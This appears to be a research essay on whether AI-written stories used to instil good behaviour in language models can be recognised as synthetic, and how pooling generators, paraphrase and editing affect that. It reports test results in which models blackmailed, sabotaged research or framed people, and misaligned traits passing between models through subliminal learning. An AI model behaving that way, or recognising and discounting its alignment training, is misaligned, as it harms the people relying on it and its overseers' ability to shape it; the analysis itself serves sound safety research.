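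The last signal is the lack of references to the stories elsewhere. Well-known fiction leaves traces in reviews, catalogues, interviews and arguments between readers, and *Alignment pretraining could backfire* lists the absence of such traces among the things that could expose planted stories. The detection studies do not measure this. *StoryScope* excludes outside context, and Binoculars and Pangram classify a text by its wording. But a model trained on the stories also learns from the rest of the corpus, where such traces would appear.

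The lack of any mention elsewhere is weak evidence that a single short story is synthetic, because most amateur fiction online probably goes undiscussed. If nine in ten human-written stories had no mention elsewhere and no synthetic story did, finding none would raise the odds that a story is synthetic by a factor of only about 1.1. The evidence is stronger when thousands of stories on the same unusual subject are mentioned nowhere else, or when a single text claims to report a famous event that no other source mentions.

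### How separable one story can be

Most detectors give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more machine-written stories but also flags more human ones, so detectors can only be compared at comparable thresholds. One solution is to fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the true-positive rate. Another is to report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

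The AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is because it gives no special weight to low false-positive rates, which matter most when machine-written text is rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, applied to 10,000 texts of which 1% are machine-written. It flags 95 of the 100 machine-written texts and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only 16% of the texts it flags are machine-written. Synthetic documents were about as rare in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. A model in those experiments that recognised them this well and discounted everything it flagged would mostly have discounted human writing.

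However good the detector, the overlap between human and machine writing limits its accuracy. Let H(x) and M(x) be the probabilities that a human source and a machine source produce the text x. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σₓ |M(x) − H(x)|,

which is also the largest gap in probability that the two sources give to any one event. The event can be "this detector flags the text", so the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with 1% false positives can catch at most 11% of machine-written texts.

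Adding up this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues prove:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC between 0.55 (½ + TV/2) and the upper bound of 0.595. Any observer judging a single story from such a source would therefore do little better than chance. Catching 90% of machine-written stories with 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89.

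Nobody can calculate TV for real stories, because there are far too many possible texts, but the difference in how often a measurable feature appears in the two sources gives a minimum. *StoryScope* found that 81% of machine-written stories conveyed emotion through bodily sensations, compared with 38% of human ones. If those rates are accurate, this feature alone shows that TV is at least 0.43 for these sources.

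Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text to shrink as models improved. They found some support for this in the GPT-2 family, where larger models came closer to human text on a simplified measure. Trained classifiers in *StoryScope* still had near-perfect scores, which suggests that fiction by 2026 models is not yet hard to detect, at least when the models write from ordinary prompts. Better models can imitate people more closely, but developers also train them to be helpful assistants, which may make their prose less like human writing.

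TV also depends on which human writing the stories are compared with. As Schnell points out, a novelist revising a paragraph for the fifteenth time and a schoolchild in an exam draw from different distributions. Synthetic stories might be close to amateur science fiction and far from the fiction in literary magazines, so anyone claiming that they are indistinguishable has to specify the human writing as well as the observer.

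Length matters too, because a longer text contains everything in the shorter one and so can only help an ideal observer. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that the best possible AUROC on news and encyclopedia passages rose from 0.58 to 0.97 when the observer used sequences of six words instead of single words. The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because they had only 500 passages of each kind. Most six-word sequences would occur just once in a sample that small, which makes two sources look different even when they are not.

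### Why a corpus is harder to hide

Differences that are negligible in one story add up over many. If TV is 0.1, some feature must be 10 percentage points more common in one source than in the other. Suppose it appears in 30% of human-written stories and 40% of machine-written ones. An observer who finds it in one story learns little about which source the story came from. But in 1,000 stories, the observer should find it in about 300 if people wrote them and about 400 if a machine did. An observer who guesses that a machine wrote them whenever the count is above 350, and that people did otherwise, will seldom be wrong.

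Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a general result. For n independent stories, the probability of landing on the wrong side of the line is at most exp(−n·TV²/2) for either source. The total variation distance between whole collections, TVₙ, therefore satisfies

TVₙ ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−n·TV²/2).

With TV = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 1 − 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.99. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the best observer's error rate is (1 − TV)/2, so it falls from 45% for one story to less than 1% for the collection. In an experiment with real text, Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

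Anthropic's later set had about 12,000 stories. At that size, the formula gives a TVₙ of at least 0.5 whenever the single-story distance is above roughly 0.015. To be sure of fooling an ideal observer of the whole set, a developer would have to make each story almost indistinguishable from human writing.

The formula understates the danger from rare features. If "Sarah Chen" appears in one human-written story in 1,000 and one synthetic story in 20, the gap is 4.9 percentage points, and the formula gives no useful guarantee until the observer has nearly 580 stories. But an observer with only 100 stories could check whether the name appears in at least two of them, which would be true of about 96% of synthetic collections and fewer than 1% of human ones.

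All of this assumes that the observer knows which stories belong together. The formula compares a set of synthetic stories with a set of human ones, but a developer may scatter the synthetic stories among unrelated documents. If 12,000 synthetic stories are spread through 1.2 million documents, a feature that is 10 percentage points more common in the stories is only 0.1 points more common in the whole corpus. Counting that feature across the corpus may therefore not detect the stories.

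A trained model could, however, group the documents by subject instead of counting across the whole corpus. The synthetic stories would be easy to group because thoughtful, well-behaved AI characters are unusual in human fiction. Scattering the stories would then do little to hide them. Whether models do this has to be tested, since it can't be derived from the formula.

The observer also has to know what each source's writing looks like. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that the result for multiple samples assumes both distributions are known. A large model has been trained on a lot of human fiction, but there may be too little human fiction about kind AIs for it to learn what such stories normally look like. It might then mistake a difference in subject for a difference in authorship.

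The stories must also be independent, and stories from the same outline are not. In the analysis by Chakraborty and colleagues, related samples add less new evidence, so the observer needs more of them. In fiction, the similarities between related stories may themselves be a clue. If a hundred people completed Kafka's story separately, it is unlikely that half would send the traveller down the second street on the left.

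### Finding the patterns before training

A developer can search the stories for repeated patterns before training on them. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind built a tool for this while using synthetic documents and chats to teach Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. Some of the early chats showed the model asking for clarification when a request was unclear. Each chat was reasonable on its own, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the request was "What is 1+1?".

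The tool begins with a scan, in which a language model reads batches of examples and lists the structures, rhetorical devices and behaviours that recur within each batch. It then clusters the results by merging duplicates and dropping any pattern that appeared in only one scan. In the next step, called autorating, a language model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern and counts the matches under both a loose and a strict definition. Some false alarms in the scan are acceptable because this count shows how common each pattern is.

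The team used the results to test the effect of removing patterns from the training data. They chose two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the chats. In one, the response opened by directly agreeing with or rejecting the user's premise, and in the other, it opened by validating the user's feelings. For each pattern, they removed the chats that contained it and retrained the model. Direct openings fell from 52% to 41%, and validating openings fell from 26% to 20%.

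Most of each habit remained after the examples that showed it were removed. The model may have also learned these openings from its other training data, or the filter may have missed weaker cases. All the versions trained on synthetic chats did about equally well on a test of whether the model endorses a user's delusions, so the test score did not show that their habits differed. Filtering stories could have a different effect from filtering these chats, because a model may copy an assistant's phrasing more readily than a narrator's.

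The tool also found problems in the team's midtraining documents, which are closer to stories. In a pattern the team calls the "conversion arc", a character criticises Gemini for something it did, then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team suspected that this taught the model a muddled lesson. In another pattern, "propaganda", the text praises the model in generic corporate language with little support. The team told the generator to avoid both. They consider the search for patterns very helpful, but did not run a controlled comparison to measure its effect. They expect other generators to need different lists of patterns to avoid.

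The procedure finds patterns that are common in synthetic text, but not all of them distinguish it from human text. People also write stories in which a sceptic has a change of heart, for example. To find out what gives the synthetic stories away, a developer would have to run the same count on human-written fiction and compare the rates, much as *StoryScope* did.

A scan of a few batches is more likely to miss rare patterns. It would probably miss the sabotage stories in *Story Imprinting*, because a random batch of 20 stories would contain two or more of them only about 4% of the time.

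## Drawing stories from several generator models

When one generator model writes every story, the names and phrases it overuses recur throughout the corpus. A developer can find them and tell the generator to avoid them, but it may then overuse others. Another approach is to use several generators, so that no single model's patterns run through all the stories.

### How pooling works

The developer starts with story briefs, which are short outlines of the setting, the characters and what the AI character does. It assigns the briefs at random to generators from different model families, meaning models that different companies trained separately. Random assignment mixes the generators within each subject. If one generator instead wrote all the hospital stories and another wrote all the stories set on ships, a trained model that grouped the stories by subject would have only one generator's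 habits in each group.

Every generator gets the same instructions about length and format, and a script strips out headings, bold type and closing remarks to the user. The developer then applies the same quality filter to all the stories, generates more with any model that lost more than its share of stories, and shuffles the full set.

Suppose a feature appears in a share h of human-written stories and a share mᵢ of the stories by generator i. In an equal pool of k generators, the feature appears in a share m̄ = (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k. The pool therefore differs from human writing by

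m̄ − h = [(m₁ − h) + … + (mₖ − h)]/k,

which is the average of the generators' own differences. These invented figures show what that means for three kinds of feature.

| Feature | Human stories | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C | Equal pool | Gap from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase all three overuse | 1% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 9 points |
| A phrase only C overuses | 1% | 1% | 1% | 13% | 5% | 4 points |
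| A plot device they use unequally | 30% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 30% | 0 points |

Pooling does not narrow the gap for the first phrase. It is still nine points, the same as for generator B alone and wider than the seven points for generator A. An observer with 100 stories from one source could identify the source by checking whether at least four contain the phrase, and would be wrong less than 2% of the time for either source. Adding more generators that overuse the phrase as much would not help.

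For the second phrase, the gap falls from 12 points in C's own stories to four in the pool, and would fall to 1.2 with ten generators. By the formula for whole collections in the previous section, the number of stories an observer needs is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so cutting the gap to a third means the observer needs about nine times as many stories.

A uses the plot device too rarely and C uses it too often, so the gaps seem to disappear to an observer who treats the pool as a single source. Someone who can sort the stories by generator will still find the 15-point gaps in A's and C's stories.

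The pool's total variation distance from human writing is likewise at most the average of the generators' distances, but it can be greater than the best generator's distance. If one generator writes much more like a person than the others, the developer may do better to use it alone.

### How easily a model could sort the pool

Generators have styles distinct enough for a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and finetuned a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right on 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

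Much of this fingerprint is in the choice of words. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each response, a classifier still identified the source 88.9% of the time. With every word masked, leaving only the formatting, accuracy was 73.1%, so giving all the generators the same format is worthwhile. But a shared format doesn't remove the fingerprint. Among four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary prompts, 93.0% when the prompt set a maximum length, and 91.4% when it required plain text.

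These were mostly answers to chat prompts, and fiction could differ, but the fingerprints do carry over between kinds of text. A classifier trained on chat responses from the four smaller models scored 98.9% on the same models' responses to prompts from Cosmopedia, a dataset designed for generating synthetic training text.

The results also suggest that mixing four unrelated models would dilute each one's habits more than mixing four sizes of one model. Sun and colleagues found four sizes of Qwen2.5 much harder to tell apart than unrelated models, with an accuracy of 59.8% against 25% for guessing. Changing how a generator samples its words adds even less variety. A classifier could barely distinguish Llama's responses under different sampling methods, so running one generator at several temperatures (settings for how random its choices are) is no substitute for using several generators.

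If five generators write 12,000 stories, each writes an average of 2,400, whereas 12,000 human stories would normally come from thousands of people. A model trained on the generated stories has no labels showing which generator wrote each one, but it may learn to recognise all five styles anyway, because doing so would help it predict the stories. It may also have seen plenty of text on the web that people posted as the work of ChatGPT or Claude.

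### Habits that the generators share

Models differ in style but tend to produce the same ideas, so a pool of stories from several models may still not look human as a whole. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. The study converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1.

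Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. A single model's answers averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, so switching models often changed the answer little more than asking the same model again. Some of the overlap was word for word, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a line of phone cases with the phrase "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

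These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the original data, using only pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 in a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but their answers score above 0.8 about two to three times as often as this stricter baseline, not hundreds of times as often.

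Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined a result from Jiang and colleagues, who had pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. Those 50 would all come from one model if every model wrote in its own separate way, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is nearer to one than to 22, which fits the finding that each generator has its own fingerprint as well as habits it shares with the others.

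The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, and found that 90.2% compared time to a river. The share was 80.5% among 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer who pooled all 43 models would still get a river metaphor about nine times out of ten.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, so a river metaphor doesn't necessarily mean that a model wrote the story. It helps readers detect synthetic text only if models use it more often than people do, and neither study has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid writers but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

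*StoryScope* does have a human sample, and its figures for machine-written stories combine five generators in nearly equal numbers, so it effectively tests pooling. The wide gaps in the previous section, such as the 43-point gap for conveying emotion through bodily sensations, therefore persist after pooling, and a classifier could still recognise the pooled stories from plot and character alone. This is the best evidence that pooling leaves machine-written fiction easy to recognise, at least when the generators write from ordinary prompts.

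Models from rival companies may be so alike partly because they are trained on one another's output. Sun and colleagues finetuned two unrelated base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before the finetuning, but only 59.8% afterwards. In another test, they trained a classifier on responses from all the models but one, then had it assign the left-out model's responses to one of the others. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. This suggests that models from different companies can be less independent than they appear, though it doesn't show that Grok was trained on ChatGPT's output.

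Better briefs might do more than extra generators. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to work out what most models would write and do something else. The most effective ones cut the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were too vague to classify.

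The variety of each generator's own writing matters too. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had small models from six families rewrite web pages in formats such as maths problems and tutorials. They then trained new models on the output of one generator at a time. Qwen 3 opened 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems with the word "Problem:". SmolLM2 followed the instructions less faithfully, and many of its problems lacked a complete solution, but its output was much more varied and produced better models. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to variety, although SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically in rewriting. If the same is true of fiction, a developer should check how repetitive each generator is before adding it to the pool.

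### Base models as writers

Nearly all the generators discussed so far were assistants, and post-training seems to create part of their fingerprint. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier correctly identified the source of a text 96.3% of the time for four assistants and 87.3% of the time for their base models. The two groups wrote from different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Still, base models learn mostly from text by people, so they are natural candidates for writing stories that look human.

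A base model does not follow instructions, so the prompt has to look like a document in which the desired story comes next. Anthropic's first set of stories came from a base model, and Kutasov and colleagues give the prompt. It opens with Claude's constitution, followed by a statement that Anthropic asked Claude for fictional stories about superintelligent AI and that one of them, of a given length, appears below. After a note that the AI in the story embodies the constitution, the prompt ends with a title, and the base model writes the story.

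This prompt helps keep the AI character in line with the constitution, but it does little to hide the story's origin because it names Claude as the author. A base model that has seen Claude's writing during pretraining may imitate it. To make the stories seem more human-written, a developer could present them as entries in a magazine or an anthology, but would have to check that the AI characters still behaved as intended. Kutasov and colleagues did not test how recognisable their stories were.

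Base models also make mistakes and wander off topic. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, propose a compromise called Base-Refine, in which a base model writes a draft from three examples and an assistant model improves it while keeping its central idea. They tested the method on emails, newsgroup posts, question answering, maths problems and coding questions, but not on fiction.

The base model's drafts were more varied than the assistant's on three of the four tasks where the researchers compared them. For maths problems, the average similarity between two texts was 0.313 for the Llama base model and 0.421 for the assistant version. For newsgroup posts, where the models chose their own topics, the base model covered 19 of the 20 newsgroups in 500 posts and the assistant covered 14. The base model's drafts were not more varied for coding questions, because it kept copying phrases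 from its examples. Refinement barely changed the spread of similarity on the two tasks where the researchers plotted it.

Zhu and colleagues measured how real each text looked by showing GPT-4o one synthetic text alongside three real ones and asking it to pick the one of lowest quality. If GPT-4o guessed at random, it would miss the synthetic text 75% of the time. It usually identified the base model's drafts more often than the assistant's writing, and refinement made the drafts harder to identify on every task.

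On some tasks, GPT-4o failed to identify the synthetic text well over 75% of the time, so the synthetic text looked more genuine than the real texts. Zhu and colleagues explain that a very typical text is hard to pick out, while real collections include unusual texts that look suspicious. But to someone examining the whole corpus, thousands of very typical stories with no unusual ones among them would be a strong sign that a machine wrote them. A developer who selects stories one at a time for how human they look could therefore make the corpus easier to recognise as synthetic.

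Base-Refine has another weakness as a way to hide that text is synthetic. Its similarity scores mostly measure what a text is about, so they can stay the same while the assistant replaces the draft's wording with its own. If one assistant refines every draft, the words it overuses may recur throughout the corpus. Dividing the drafts among several assistants would make each one's habits less frequent, but not the habits they share. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a detector could recognise the refined texts.

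### Generators finetuned on human authors

Finetuning a generator on a particular writer's work can also change its style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared passages by expert writers with passages in which a model imitated well-known authors. Detectors flagged 97% of the model's passages as machine-written when it was only prompted, and 3% after the researchers finetuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works.

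Finetuning also changed readers' preferences. In blind paired comparisons, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human writers to the prompted model, but preferred the finetuned model to the human writers. The odds ratio in favour of the finetuned model was 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style and 1.87 for writing quality, where 1 would mean no preference. College-educated general readers favoured the finetuned model by a wider margin.

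This effect is much larger than any reported for pooling, but it was measured only with human readers and existing detectors. Those detectors had presumably not been trained on output from these finetuned models. A classifier trained on labelled examples might do far better, as happened in *StoryScope*. Finetuning might also change a generator's wording enough to evade detectors but leave its patterns of plot and character in place.

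If a single finetuned generator wrote all 12,000 stories, they would share one novelist's voice and form an obvious group. A developer could instead finetune 30 copies of a generator, each on a different author, and have each copy write 400 stories. The stories would then have many more voices, although they would still share any habits that finetuning had failed to change. Few novelists have written much about kind AI characters, so the copies would also have little to imitate on that subject. Many authors are suing AI companies over the use of their books, which could limit a developer to writers who agree or whose work is out of copyright.

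### Traces that readers cannot see

A generator can also influence the trained model through patterns that seem unrelated to the text's meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers and finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

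The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. It did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose the generator is a copy of the trained model that has been changed by a small step of training. A small step of training on the generator's output, on any subject, will then not move the trained model further from the generator and will usually bring it closer. The proof requires both models to start from the same parameters.

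A developer can therefore avoid most of this risk by choosing generators that do not share a base model with the trained model. Pooling alone is not enough, because if one of three generators shares that base, a third of the stories could still pass on that generator's traits. This is a realistic situation, since companies often use their own models to write training data, though nobody seems to have measured the effect with stories. The effect would not always be harmful, since a well-behaved generator might pass on good traits. It also has little to do with discounting, because the trained model can pick up a trait without recognising that a machine wrote the text.

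A trained model learns a generator's visible style even when the two come from different model families. Sun and colleagues finetuned one copy of a Qwen base model on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies' own responses apart 98.9% of the time.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text produces faintly watermarked text. Someone who knew the watermark's rule could detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Because the watermark is a pattern in the text, a model can learn it without sharing a base model with the generator. Learning it may be harder for a model that divides words into different tokens, because the rule applies to the generator's tokens.

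Pooling dilutes a watermark but does not hide it from someone who knows the watermarking rule. Suppose one of three generators uses green tokens 60% of the time and the other two use them 50% of the time, as unmarked text does. The pool's average is then about 53.3%. Across 12,000 stories of 2,000 tokens each, that is about 800,000 more green tokens than expected by chance, or more than 300 standard deviations if the tokens are independent. The trained model does not know the rule and would have to learn the pattern from the stories, which is much harder. A developer who wants to be sure there is no watermark can download open-weight generators and run them on its own machines, where it controls how they choose each token.

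## Paraphrase by machine and editing by people

Pooling stories from several generators dilutes the patterns particular to each one but not the patterns they share. To remove the shared patterns, a developer has to change the stories after they are generated. A paraphrase changes the wording sentence by sentence and keeps the meaning. In critique and rewrite, a language model lists a story's faults and then writes a new version, which may differ in content as well as wording. A human editor can work line by line, or can restructure the story by cutting a scene, changing the ending or giving the narrator another voice.

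The limits of each operation are fairly predictable from what it changes.

| Signal | Paraphrase | Critique and rewrite | Human editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases that models overuse | Removes some, adds the paraphraser's own | Removes those the reviewer looks for, adds the reviewer's own | Removes those that bother the editor |
| Watermark | Weakens it, if the paraphraser has none | Weakens it, if the reviewer has none | Weakens it where the editor changes words |
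| Plot and character | Leaves them | Can change them, if the instructions ask for it | Leaves them, unless the editor restructures the story |
| Names and plots that recur across stories | Leaves most of them | Leaves most of them, unless the reviewer has a list | Leaves most of them, unless the editor has a list |
| No mention of the story elsewhere | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Recurring names and plots are hard to fix by paraphrasing or editing because paraphrasers, reviewers and editors usually handle one story at a time. They need to know what the other stories contain, and can find out by searching the whole set, as Google DeepMind did.

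### What a paraphrase leaves behind

Krishna, Song and colleagues ran the best-known test of paraphrase in 2023, when detectors were much weaker. For *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, they trained a paraphrasing model called DIPPER on 6.3 million pairs of passages from novels with more than one English translation. Two translators of the same page choose different words and often split the sentences differently, so the model learned to reword and reorder whole paragraphs.

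The team had three language models continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens and paraphrased each continuation once. They then ran five detectors, each set to flag 1% of human text. These are the shares of GPT-2 XL's texts that the detectors caught before and after the strongest paraphrase, which changed roughly 60% of the words and reordered content.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
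| Watermark detector | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 28.5% |

By an automatic measure of meaning, about 94% of these paraphrases were at least as close to their originals as two human translations of the same passage are on average. So most of the paraphrases that the detectors missed had kept their original meaning.

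RankGen, in the last row, instead caught twice as many texts after paraphrasing as before, perhaps because a paraphraser is also a language model and leaves signs of its own. Some of these detectors caught little to begin with. With text from GPT-3.5, the most capable of the three generators, OpenAI's classifier caught 30% of the originals and GPTZero 7%. A drop from such a low starting point is weak evidence about the detectors of 2026.

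A different kind of detector still caught most paraphrased text. Krishna and colleagues proposed that a company store everything its model writes and check a suspect text by searching the store for anything with a similar meaning. With 15 million texts in the store, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages, again at 1% false positives. The researchers point out that this works however human the writing looks. Sadasivan and colleagues proved their limit for an observer who knows only how each source tends to write, so it does not apply to a detector that has a record of what the model wrote.

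A trained model has no such record, but it can compare the stories with one another. Paraphrasing 40 stories from the same outline produces 40 differently worded accounts of the same events, and a model that represents what a story is about could still group them.

Repeatedly paraphrasing a text may defeat even a search by meaning. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such a search by 75%. According to the survey, nobody knows whether the texts still meant the same thing afterward. For a training story, preserving the meaning matters more than the detection rate, because the story is useless if the AI character no longer does what the outline required.

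Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) note in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that neither paraphrase nor "humanization" (rewriting meant to make machine text look human) removed all the signs that experienced readers relied on in the study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer. One would expect this, since rewording a formulaic story leaves the formula in place.

Detectors have also changed since 2023. Some are now trained on human texts that a language model has edited, so they look for traces of machine rewording as well as machine authorship. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,000 texts of each kind. Two were versions of EditLens, a detector that estimates how much a machine has edited a text. They distinguished purely human texts from machine-edited ones with 87.8% and 93.1% accuracy. The third classifier was only 69.8% accurate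 on that task, but it was the best at distinguishing machine-edited human texts from fully machine-written ones, with 93.2% accuracy.

Both results suggest that paraphrasing is a poor disguise. If a detector can often find a machine's edits in human writing, paraphrasing a machine-written story with another model is unlikely to make it look human to that detector. And if human writing is still recognizable after a machine edits it, a machine's draft may also be recognizable after someone else edits it. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' classifier, which identified generators by their style, still worked after another model had rewritten the responses. But the edited texts in the 2026 test were originally written by people, so its results apply to paraphrased synthetic stories only by analogy.

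### Critique and rewrite

Developers who train on synthetic documents usually have a model revise them, but making them pass as human writing is rarely the main reason. In Anthropic's pipeline, a Claude instance receives each draft with the constitution, lists the problems it finds, and then writes an improved version. It is told that most documents will need only minor edits, and it may copy a document unchanged if it finds nothing wrong.

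The reviewer's instructions are to check whether the document represents the constitution accurately, oversimplifies anything or makes up details about the outside world, and not to dwell on formatting or framing. The only instruction about style is that the documents should read as if a model that had internalised the constitution had written them. A reviewer who followed this literally would make a document sound more like Claude, which would make its origin easier to detect.

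Kutasov and colleagues report how well a set of chats worked without this rewrite, but not how well the documents or stories did. In the chats, users describe an ethical dilemma and Claude advises them. To make each chat, Claude drafted the user's message, revised it, wrote a reply, and then rewrote the reply using the relevant part of the constitution. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

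| Version of the chats | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| All steps | about 1% |
| Without revising the user's message | 2% |
| Without rewriting the reply | 19% |

The rate was 22% before any of this training, so training on the chats without the final rewrite barely changed it, even though Claude had already tried to follow the constitution when writing the replies in them.

Revising the messages was partly meant to make them look human. According to the guidance, the drafts introduce the user by name, explain too much and are too well organised, and the revised versions should be closer to what a real person would type. Skipping this step raised misalignment by only one percentage point, which was within the margin of error. Nearly all of the benefit came from the rewrite that improved the advice.

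This is the closest thing to a comparison between disguise and content in Anthropic's results, but it is not a fair one. Developers commonly train a model to predict only the assistant's side of a chat. If Anthropic did so here, the model never had to learn the wording of the user's messages, so their style had less opportunity to matter than it would in a story, where the model learns to predict every sentence.

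The results for planted facts also suggest that revision helps by improving content. In *Believe It or Not*, consistency and directness mattered much more than realism. One round of revision strengthened the model's belief in the false claims, but a second left that belief the same or slightly weaker, perhaps because the first had already fixed the contradictions and vague passages. More rounds of revision won't necessarily help.

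Google DeepMind's team came to value the same step while training Gemini 3 Flash. They advise developers on a budget to save their best model for critique and rewriting, and to let it rewrite from scratch. In their experience, a model can do better by criticising a bad response and replacing it than by answering once. They suggest that criticising may be easier than writing because some mistakes only become apparent once they are written down. Their reviewers looked for both naturalness and the intended traits, and the team did not test the two aims separately.

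Starting from a blank page can weaken concealment because the reviewer chooses every word. If one reviewer handles every story, the pool of generators no longer adds much variety in wording. A developer could assign several reviewers at random, as it did with the generators.

The choice of reviewer matters too. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* tested how well models chose the better of two texts, one by a person and one by a machine. On one set of pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the human experts only 7.5% of the time, and a later reasoning model, o3, agreed 67.7% of the time. Pangram, a commercial detector, matched the experts on every pair when the text it rated as less machine-like was taken as its choice. GPT-4o therefore chose the machine's text in more than nine pairs out of ten. A developer who uses a model like that to pick or polish stories could end up with the most machine-like ones. Newer models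 may judge better, but developers could easily check a reviewer this way before using it.

### What human editors change

People may notice faults that a model would leave uncorrected. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) documented how professional writers edit machine-written prose. The researchers turned 1,057 paragraphs from published fiction and creative non-fiction into writing prompts, about four-fifths of them for fiction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each responded to a third of the prompts, and their paragraphs averaged 205 words. The prompts already included instructions to be original and to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

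Eight writers first edited 200 of these paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 resulting labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers then edited the full set and assigned each of their 8,035 changes to a category. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the changes, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The remaining categories were purple prose, a lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense. The writers used the label "other" only ten times.

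The proportions were similar for all three generators, and the writers' quality scores did not differ significantly between them. This is further evidence that models from different companies share their faults, so editors can work on a pooled set of stories without separate instructions for each generator.

Most of the changes were small. Replacements made up 74%, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. Excluding deletions, about 70% of the changes kept the original meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. The researchers acknowledge that their cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Changes that altered the meaning often replaced the model's vague wording with a specific fact. In one paragraph, a character enjoys "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The editor changed this to give her time to think of what to say, and explained that she had not told the others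 her boyfriend was black.

Besides disguising the wording, changes like that one give the story a particular situation that the model's draft lacked. They are also the hardest to allow in a training story, because an invented detail might change what the AI character knows or why it acts.

The writers saw only single paragraphs, so they could not change a plot. This kind of editing would not affect a detector that relied on subplots, chronology or endings, as the classifiers in *StoryScope* partly did. But some of the habits that *StoryScope* measured fit within a paragraph. For example, a narrator's explanation of the theme is unnecessary exposition, which the writers often cut.

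### Signs that good editing misses

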